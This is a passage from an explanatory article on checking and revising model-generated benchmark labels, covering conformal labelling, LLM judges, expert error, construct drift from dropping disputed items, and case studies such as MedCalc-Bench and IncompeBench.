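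Huang and colleagues also measured the error rate among accepted labels under a 5% limit for the whole dataset. It was 6.9% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU and 12.9% for an older image model on ImageNet. Both rates can exceed 5% without violating the limit, because it applies to the whole dataset rather than to the accepted labels alone.

If a team sends all of a benchmark's uncertain items to people, a limit on the error rate of the whole dataset is usually more useful, because an error in any label can affect the scores. Conformal labelling suits a team that will release only the accepted labels. In either case, the team can use its random sample to estimate the error rates of the whole dataset and of the accepted labels, and publish both.

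### Putting the likeliest errors first

Some teams already have a full set of labels and want to know which ones people should reread. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. Two reviewers checked 275 entries in FOLIO and 100 in MALLS, and found that about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. For example, one sentence means that a holiday is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula means that every relaxing holiday has both. Correcting the formulas raised the scores of three models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

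The researchers then tested whether a language model could help decide which formulas people should check first. The model judged each formula "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain), and proposed a replacement unless it answered "yes". People would first review outputs the software couldn't read, then those marked "?", "no" and finally "yes". This order is based on how often the resulting formula was right, which averaged 28% after "?", 51% after "no" and 93% after "yes" across three models and three datasets.

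With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, accuracy reached 90% after people reviewed about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. In random order, they would have had to review 76% of either dataset. The savings were much smaller with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge. Even with the best prompts, people had to review about 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS.

Much of the gain came from the model's replacements rather than the order of review. Reviewing 5% of MALLS can raise accuracy by at most 5 points, so the replacements must already have raised it from 58% to about 85%. The reviewer was also simulated by a program that perfectly corrected each formula it reviewed, which real reviewers couldn't do.

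The approach assumes that models rarely flag correct items. Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. When the assumption fails, people waste time on false alarms, and the model can replace correct labels with wrong ones that nobody reviews. On a third dataset, where every formula was already correct, the replacements lowered accuracy by up to 5%. That loss is small for a dataset with 42% errors but large for one with 2%.

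Brunello and colleagues advise testing the assumption on a small labelled sample before using the method on new data. This test matters because the model that wrongly rejected nearly all of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's harmless records would have put those records ahead of many real errors in a review queue.

One model can write the labels and another can judge them. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets and asked several models to estimate the chance that each label was wrong. The best judge was usually a model other than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o judged its own labels nearly as well on most of the datasets.

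Neither review method guarantees a limit on the number of errors that remain when people stop reading. A team could get that guarantee by using the judge's verdicts as the uncertainty scores in probably approximately correct labelling, which works with any scores. The team would still need a random sample that included items judged "yes".

### When the experts are wrong

All these guarantees assume the expert's label is correct, but experts also make mistakes. The problem is worse than in an ordinary audit because experts label the items on which the model was least certain, which are often hard for people too. If experts mislabel 10% of the 3,000 uncertain transcripts, they add 300 errors, or 3% of the dataset. With the 1% allowed for the model, the total error rate could be 4%, no better than before the review.

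*SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for online shopping products, had one expert settle the 11.1% of labels that an automatic check had flagged. This lowered the estimated error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%, assuming the expert was always right. If the expert was wrong on 10% of the flagged labels, the rate would be 3.2%. The paper gives its reliance on a single annotator as the main limitation of the procedure.

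Auditors' mistakes in the random sample can also put the cut-off in the wrong place. If they miss half of the model's errors, the fifth error they record will be about the tenth real one, and the team will keep too many of the model's labels.

It therefore makes sense to spend some of the saved labour on a second, independent label for the uncertain items. People should preferably not see the model's answer while labelling, because it can anchor their judgement, and a study cited in *Double Triangle Annotation* found that seeing it didn't make annotators faster. The paper's own procedure shows reviewers two conflicting answers instead of a single suggestion.

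### When one small category has most of the errors

The 1% limit wouldn't protect the 40 tax law transcripts from the earlier example if the model was confident about them. They make up only 0.4% of the dataset, so the finished labels could meet the limit even if nearly all 40 stayed wrong.

Huang and colleagues found a milder case in their MMLU results. The share of wrong labels among all accepted labels stayed within the 10% limit, but the share among machine learning questions exceeded it. When they ran the procedure separately for each subject, all three subjects they examined were within the limit.

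Guaranteeing each category separately requires more expert labels. With a 5% limit on the error rate and 95% confidence, experts must check at least 59 random items in a category, and find no errors, before the method can keep all of the model's other labels in that category. With only 40 tax transcripts, the team might as well have people label them all.

### When the items change

A cut-off is valid only for items like those in the random sample. If the team later adds transcripts from a different chatbot, it needs a new sample. Huang and colleagues set a cut-off using ordinary photographs and applied it to copies with altered brightness. Nearly 12% of the accepted labels were wrong, above the 10% limit. In another test, where they retrained the labelling model between rounds of acceptance, the error rate was 5.6%, above the 5% limit.

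*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) addresses such changes in labelling cells in tissue images, where the mix of cell types can change abruptly from one part of a slide to the next. Experts check a random sample of every batch, and the method uses the results to tighten or loosen the rule for the next batch. In tests with a 10% sample, up to 70% of cells needed no expert label, and the cumulative error rate stayed below the 10% limit. The method guarantees the error rate only over the long run, so a single batch can still have too many errors.

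### When the model is confident and consistently wrong

Suppose the model misreads one kind of sarcasm and mislabels all 300 transcripts it is most certain about. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them. Starting with the most certain transcript, the team would reach its fifth error after about 50 transcripts and send nearly all the others to people. The labels would still meet the 1% limit, but the model would have saved almost no work.

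If the model is overconfident about some groups of items and underconfident about others, Candès and colleagues suggest partly correcting this by using a small labelled sample to adjust the uncertainty scores in each group. For the news articles, grouping by the source's political leaning raised the share of expert labels saved from 13.7% to 16.7%.

Without a random sample, reviewers are much more likely to miss confident errors. A fixed cut-off would keep all 300 wrong labels. If a judge misread the sarcasm in the same way, it would answer "yes" to all of them, and reviewers following the FOLIO order would read them among the last items, if at all.

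## How refinement changes what a benchmark measures

A team can remove most of a benchmark's wrong labels and still end up with a different test from the one it planned. A benchmark's *construct* is the ability or property it is meant to measure, which for the chat transcripts is how well AI systems detect false claims in conversation. Repeatedly auditing, relabelling and dropping items can shift the test towards claims that are easy to detect, or towards claims that the labeller happens to treat as false. The audit figures won't show either shift, because they measure only how well the latest labels of the remaining items match the latest definition.

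### The argument and where it can fail

The argument assumes that refinement affects some items more than others. The team uses the auditors' objections to decide which labels to reconsider, which rules to write and which items to drop. When the prompt changes, the LLM relabels every item, but most labels usually stay the same, and a rule written to fix one kind of error mainly affects items of that kind. The assumption fails if people relabel the whole batch under the original definition and drop nothing.

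It also assumes that the items most likely to be kept are those on which the labeller and the auditors agree. This hardly matters in the 5% audit, because dropping the 20 transcripts whose labels the auditors rejected removes very few of the 10,000. It matters much more if the team checks every item against a substitute for human auditors, such as a second model's labels, and drops those that fail.

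The next premise is that people and models agree more often on easy items, and on items where the auditors have adopted the labeller's reading. For photographs, the first part is well established. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, note that models do better on images when more crowdworkers judge that the label fits. But an item can also look hard because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the recorded errors were on images that earlier relabelling or automated judges had flagged as mislabelled. Correcting those labels would bring the test closer to measuring what it is meant to measure.

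If all the premises hold, measured precision can rise while the test moves away from the ability it was meant to measure. This may be acceptable, since a narrower test can be better defined than the original and does little harm if its name and description change too. It becomes a problem when people still read the score as a measure of the original ability.

### What happens to scores when disputed items go

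Suppose a second model labels the 10,000 transcripts and disagrees with the first on 2,000 of them. If 1% of the labels on the 8,000 clear transcripts and 16% of those on the disputed ones are wrong, 400 labels are wrong in all, the same 4% as before. The team drops the disputed transcripts. The table shows how three systems would do if every answer were scored correctly.

| System | 8,000 clear transcripts | 2,000 disputed transcripts | All 10,000 | After dropping |
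|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 98% |
| B | 97% | 65% | 90.6% | 97% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 86.0% | 95% |

The label error rate falls from 4% to 1%, and every system's score rises. But the gap between A and C shrinks from 8.4 points to 3, and the gap between A and B from 3.8 to 1. If the systems' mistakes are independent, the 3.8-point gap is statistically significant with about 370 items, while the 1-point gap is significant only with nearly 1,900.

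Refinement can also change how the systems rank. A fourth system that gets 99% of the clear transcripts and 55% of the disputed ones right would rank third on the full test, with 90.2%, but first on the reduced one.

The disputed transcripts would have been useful even with their bad labels. If the labeller's errors are unrelated to the systems' mistakes, 16% wrong labels shrink the gap between A and C on those transcripts from 30 points to about 20, still much larger than the 3-point gap on the clear ones. Dropping the disputed transcripts is easier to justify if many have no right answer, because differences between systems on such items mean little.

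### Dropping ambiguous items

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) dropped disputed items on a large scale in *MUCH*, a benchmark that tests methods for estimating which claims in a model's answer are likely to be false. They collected 6,448 answers to factual questions in four languages, split them into 34,145 claims, and had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label each claim using passages from a relevant Wikipedia page.

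At first, the labellers could mark a claim as neutral if it was ambiguous or irrelevant. This option caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers removed it and had every claim relabelled as correct or incorrect. They then kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all its claims. That left 75.6% of the answers but only 60.8% of the claims, because a long answer has more chances to contain a disagreement. Calculated from the totals, the excluded answers averaged about 8.5 claims each, compared with 4.3 for the rest. The paper gives 5.3 for the excluded answers, but that matches the average for all answers before filtering.

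Two people labelled a random sample of 100 answers from before the filtering and 200 from after it. Cohen's kappa between them rose from 0.797 to 0.922. Human judgements played no part in the filter, so this is good evidence that it removed claims on which people tend to disagree. It doesn't show that those claims had no right answer. Two models can also disagree because one got a difficult but clear claim wrong, and a method for spotting false claims should be tested on such cases. The filtered set is also less informative about how well these methods work on long answers.

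Dentan and colleagues had a practical reason to filter, since the automatic labels cost about $50 and people would have needed roughly 100 hours to label all 34,145 claims. But at the same speed of about 350 claims an hour, people could have labelled the 13,394 excluded claims in about 38 hours. The researchers could then have removed only those that people also found ambiguous.

### Changing the definition while checking

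Auditors can also change what a benchmark measures without removing anything from it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine software practitioners wrote criteria for a model's output and graded examples. Most worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out well-known people, organisations and other named things from 100 tweets. Five changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls *criteria drift*.

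Some changes filled a gap in the rules. One participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and realised that the rule against hashtags didn't cover this. Other changes lowered the standard to fit the model. Two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the answers often fell short, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

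The study is small, and participants had at most 40 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how common drift is in a careful audit. It also didn't test whether the later criteria were better. But a change of the second kind would distort an audit. Suppose 6 of the 12 false claims that the transcript labeller missed were exaggerations, such as calling a phone the best-selling of all time when it wasn't. After reading several, the auditors decide that exaggerations don't count as false. The estimated number of misses falls from 240 to 120, and recall rises from 88% to 94%. No label has changed, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a system notices exaggerations.

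A team can also revise its definitions openly and still not get the labels it wanted. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 1,300 papers about AI agent benchmarks. They refined their definitions in three rounds, edited the prompt to bring the model's labels closer to the experts' labels, and built the reference set from papers on which two experts agreed. One criterion was whether a benchmark is "process-based", meaning that its tasks depend on one another as steps in real work do. The final model marked 27.3% of the sampled papers as process-based, while the experts marked 8.8%.

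On two other criteria, whether a benchmark reports cost and whether it reports fairness, the model agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. For cost, the agreement score was 1.00 between the model and the experts and 0.64 among the experts. The model may have been very good at spotting cost figures, but using only papers the experts agreed on probably raised its score, since this removed the cases they had found difficult.

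Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their main conclusion, that no benchmark meets all the criteria, holds because the model was generally more lenient than the experts. The model was more lenient about whether tasks were process-based and realistic, but stricter about relevance to the public sector. It marked 15.2% of papers as relevant, while the experts marked 23.5%, so it could have missed a suitable benchmark.

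### Selecting items with a noisy check

A check that is right on average can still select the wrong items. Engstrom and colleagues studied this in two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several crowdworkers had said whether each candidate photograph matched its label, and the share who said yes is the photograph's *selection frequency*. Other researchers had built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, from new photographs with selection frequencies similar to those in the original. Models scored 11.7 percentage points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original, although the two sets were meant to be equally difficult.

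Engstrom and colleagues explain the mechanism with coins. If you flip each of a large pile of fair coins ten times and keep the ones that land heads every time, their recorded flips look like those of two-headed coins, but about half of their later flips will be tails. In the same way, some poor photographs had high selection frequencies by luck. The new photographs came from an unfiltered pool with more poor candidates, so luck inflated their selection frequencies more than those of the original ImageNet photographs.

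The researchers asked 40 new crowdworkers whether each photograph matched its label. Average agreement was 80.7% for ImageNet-v2 and 85.2% for ImageNet, whereas the original count, with about ten workers per photograph, had found 73% and 71%. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, the gap in model accuracy between the two datasets was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, so selection on noisy checks explained about 70% of the original drop in accuracy.

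They also derive a simple formula for the size of the effect. If n people check each photograph, the selected set is a mixture in which a share

n ÷ (n + α + β)

has the intended quality and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The constants α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. With both set to 2, ten checks per photograph give 71% of the intended quality and 40 checks give 91%. More checks reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

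The same thing happens when a team keeps only labels that an auditor accepts. Suppose one auditor reads all 2,000 positive transcripts, catches 80% of the 160 wrong labels and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. The team keeps the 1,780 labels that the auditor judged correct, but 32 of them (1.8%) are wrong. A new auditor has to check a sample to estimate that error rate, for the same reason that a team can't fairly judge a prompt on the items used to revise it.

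Engstrom and colleagues mention another effect, which they couldn't measure. Crowdworkers judged the original photographs twice, several years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, so those photographs had to satisfy both standards, while the new ones only had to satisfy the later one. A relabelling loop can apply more than two standards. If the definition changes in each of five rounds and the team drops the items that fail each time, the remaining items fit all five definitions, and they may be easier than items selected using only the final definition.

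### Labels that favour similar models

Wrong labels can also favour models that make the same mistakes as the labeller. The clearest recent evidence comes from relevance labels for search engines.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight re-rankers, models that sort search results by relevance. Each re-ranker also labelled documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the researchers used each one's labels to score all eight re-rankers and BM25, an older keyword method. As judges, the re-rankers tended to give the highest scores to their own results and those of models from the same family. For example, the smaller of two RankLLaMA models ranked itself first and the larger one second, while the larger one reversed the order. Judges from two of the families also rated a third family, Rank1, much lower, sometimes almost as low as BM25. Human labels put Rank1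 well above BM25, and may still have underrated it because people hadn't judged many of the documents it found.

The same study contains a good argument that model labels are often adequate. UMBRELA, a labelling method based on GPT-4o, agreed only moderately with people on individual documents (Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50). Yet when Meng and colleagues ranked 35 to 63 search systems in each of five collections by average precision, UMBRELA's labels gave nearly the same order as human labels. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was between 0.85 and 0.95. A value of 0.90 means about 95% of pairs of systems are in the same order.

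*NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search benchmark, also found that a model labelled too many documents as relevant but could still be used to compare systems on scores that give more credit to relevant documents near the top of the results. It couldn't be used to compare them on the share of the first ten results that were relevant, or on the share of all relevant documents that appeared in those ten.

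Scores from automatic and human labels can correlate strongly overall even when the automatic labels favour a few systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) simulated the extreme case by using UMBRELA to re-sort the results of systems from a 2024 search competition, then scoring them with both UMBRELA's labels and human ones. The re-sorted systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 out of 1 with human labels, and UMBRELA's labels inflated their scores. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a real entry in the same competition that consistently scored higher with automatic labels than with human ones.

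It is unclear how much this affects ordinary benchmarks. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) said the size of these biases had mostly not been measured, and the later re-ranker results cover models that do the same narrow task as the judge. Two general-purpose chatbots from different companies may share fewer mistakes than those models do, or more if they learned from similar text.

Refinement can favour one model over another even when every remaining label is correct. In the earlier example, two models are each right on 95% of items, and the labeller is wrong on 8%. One model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's, while the other model shares half of the labeller's mistakes. If perfect auditors find all the labeller's errors and the team corrects them, both models score 95%. If the team drops those items instead, the first model still scores 95%, but the second scores 98.9%,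 because most of its mistakes were on the dropped items. A team that can establish the right answer should therefore correct the label and keep the item.

### IncompeBench and its two versions

*IncompeBench* published two versions of its labels in response to an audit. The benchmark has 500 search requests and 1,574 half-minute music clips, all by the composer Kevin MacLeod. Gemini 3 Pro rated about 128,000 pairs of requests and clips on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full match), where 1 meant that the clip was only loosely related to the request.

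Three people, one of them a professional musician, then judged 385 pairs without seeing Gemini's ratings. They discussed disagreements until they agreed on a single answer for each pair. The sample was spread across the four ratings and the different styles of request.

| Gemini's rating | Share that people confirmed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 94% |

Nearly all the wrong 1s should have been 0s, so Gemini rated loosely related music too high. If the sample was split evenly, the 83% comes from about 96 pairs and has an interval of roughly 74% to 90%. The paper also reports that 0.5% of the wrong 1s should have been 3s. That can't be a count from this audit, which would have found only about 16 wrong 1s, but the reported overall direction of the errors is probably right.

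The lenient version of the benchmark keeps all the ratings. The strict version counts only 2s and 3s as relevant, so the labeller's main weakness, confusing 0s with 1s, no longer matters. This doesn't correct any ratings, and it also discards the 83% of 1s that were right. The strict version tests whether a system finds music that clearly fits the request, while the lenient version also counts music with only some connection to it.

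Unlike in the transcript example, scores are lower on the strict version, because loosely related clips no longer earn credit. The best of four music-search models fell from 0.698 on the main measure in the lenient version to 0.570 in the strict one, and the worst fell from 0.594 to 0.460. All four models ranked in the same order on both versions, and the gap between best and worst hardly changed, but four models are too few to show that the choice of version never affects a ranking.

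The audit also can't show which relevant clips are missing. Of the 787,000 possible pairs, Gemini rated only those that a group of search models had suggested. The group included all four models that the paper tests. A new model that finds good music the others overlooked could score lower for it, whichever version a researcher uses.

### MedCalc-Bench and its recomputed labels

The audit of MedCalc-Bench provides stronger evidence for revision, though its headline figures need careful reading. The benchmark's designers used GPT-3.5 to match patients' notes with medical scores, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and scripts to calculate the answers. Some errors were obvious. One label used a physiologically impossible albumin value, perhaps because GPT-4 had confused albumin with haemoglobin. Another included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

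Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each of the 1,047 test labels five times, with access to web search and a calculator but not to the original label. They generally accepted an answer if at least four of the five runs agreed, which gave new labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were judgments that the score can't be computed from the note. The estimate of "at least 27%" comes from these 286 items, which are 27.3% of the test set.

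Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 items on which the two sets of labels differed widely, with one physician per item. In most cases, the physician saw neither label. The recomputed label matched the physician's answer in 74% of cases (interval 60% to 84%), and the original label matched it in 20% (interval 11% to 33%).

This shows that the new labels were much better where the two sets disagreed most. It doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark; Berriche and colleagues similarly warn that the error rate among flagged questions doesn't apply to the rest. It also weakens the "at least" in the 27% estimate. If the physicians would uphold 20% of the original labels on all 286 flagged items, about 229 of those labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set. Some of the upheld labels may have been slightly off, because the comparison allowed a difference of one point on most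 whole-number scores. The true total could still be above 27%, because the 160 items without a new label and the 601 on which both sets agree may also contain errors.

Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the revised labels than with the original labels on the same 887 items, so dropping items didn't cause the rise. But Gemini produced most of the revised labels, and another model that misreads a scoring rule the same way Gemini does would get credit for its mistake. The exact size of the rise is therefore uncertain, though the physicians' verdicts make a large rise plausible.

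Dropping the other 160 items may also have affected the final scores. Gemini's runs gave inconsistent results on these items, so the items are probably harder on average. A model that scored 85% on the 887 items kept and 50% on the 160 dropped would score about 80% on the whole test.

The physicians' comments suggest that some items needed a better question rather than a better label. A note might describe a patient over several weeks without saying which day the score was for. The answer can also depend on the guideline. To convert a high dose of methadone to its morphine equivalent, an older US guideline multiplies it by 12 and the current one by 4.7. Ye and colleagues advise keeping unanswerable items, with "not available" as the correct label. This avoids selection, but the test then also measures whether a model declines when it should.

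### The case for continual revision

Supporters of revision argue that leaving a benchmark unchanged doesn't preserve what it was meant to measure if its labels were wrong from the start. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which is about choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence, notes that the best systems now score within a point of one another. With gaps that small, a few percent of wrong labels can decide the systems' order, so leaving the labels unrevised also affects what the benchmark measures.

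*DeepFact* (2026) proposes revising a benchmark's labels through a procedure called *audit-then-score*. Its benchmark tests whether AI systems can check claims in research reports, a task on which experts also make mistakes. A system first takes the test with the current labels. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence and a written reason. An auditor, who can be a human expert or a trusted AI agent, compares the submission with the reason for the existing label and decides whether to change the label. The system receives its official score after this audit, based on the updated labels. Revision stops when the audit budget runs out, or when results stabilise on a small set of items with carefully established answers.

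*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the same project, argues that a model's apparent error is sometimes a sign that "the benchmark itself is ambiguous, incomplete, or wrong." The MedCalc-Bench and ImageNet-Hard results support this. Part of the argument against refinement does not apply to this procedure, because it corrects disputed items instead of dropping them and requires a reason for each change.

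The weakness of audit-then-score is that only a disagreement prompts a review. In the earlier example, two models are each right on 95% of items, and 8% of the labels are wrong. On a yes-or-no test with a perfect auditor, the model with independent mistakes challenges nearly all the wrong labels and scores 95.4%. The model that resembles the labeller challenges only half of them and scores 99%, because it never challenges the mistakes it shares with the labeller. If the auditor considers both models' challenges before scoring either, both score about 95.2%. Audit-then-score therefore works best with several dissimilar challengers and a random check of unchallenged labels.

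### Safeguards

A fixed written definition is the simplest protection against drifting criteria. The team dates it and applies it unchanged for a whole round. If the auditors find a gap, they note it and finish the round. The team then writes a new version, and the auditors apply it to every item they have read, including those whose labels they accepted. Otherwise, the new rule would excuse or correct only the labels that someone had questioned. The rule for settling disputes should be fixed too. In the study of word meanings, models helped pick out doubtful labels, but people decided each case independently under a two-out-of-three rule set in advance.

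A change log records the old label, the new label, the reason and the version of the definition for every change. By contrast, the designers of MedCalc-Bench released several updates from November 2025, each as a replacement for the original, with only brief notes on what had changed. Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Anthropic's published scores suggests that the company used the original version. Without a version number beside each score, readers may mistake a change in the labels for an improvement in the models.

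Teams should also report scores before and after each round, and separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of dropping items. In the transcript example, system A scores 91.7% on all the transcripts with the original labels, 94.4% on all the transcripts with corrected labels, and 98% on the clear transcripts alone. Publishing all three figures shows that corrections add 2.7 points and dropping the disputed transcripts adds another 3.6. For system C, corrections add less than 1 point and dropping the disputed transcripts adds 9.

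*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which revises tests of how well models apply written policies, explains when scores from before and after a revision can be compared. If the question and its materials stay the same, researchers can score the same responses with both the old and new labels. If they restore a missing paragraph or rewrite the question, the models have to answer again, and the old and new scores come from different tests. The paper keeps items without a supported answer as unresolved and notes that leaving them out changes the population the score describes.

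The team should therefore publish the dropped items, along with the reason each was dropped. Other researchers can then score systems on them separately, or restore them if a better definition settles the answer. If most of the items were dropped because two models disagreed, and experts later agree on the answers, those items were hard but not ambiguous.

The last safeguard is a random sample that the team draws before dropping any items and has labelled by people who never see the model's labels. The sample a team sets aside to judge its last prompt can serve as this sample, as long as the auditors label it under the original definition and nothing is removed from it. The team then compares systems on this sample and on the finished benchmark. In the transcript example, systems A and C differ by 8.4 points on the full set and 3 points after items are dropped. With 400 transcripts, the margin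 of error for their gap would be about 4 points, so the team would detect the change roughly three times out of four.

Difficult items have to stay in the sample's results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one automatic method but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Both figures leave out the claims on which the two disagreed, and could be quite different if those were included. A team can address this by having a third person settle the disagreements, or by publishing the result twice, once counting the disputed items as correct and once as wrong.
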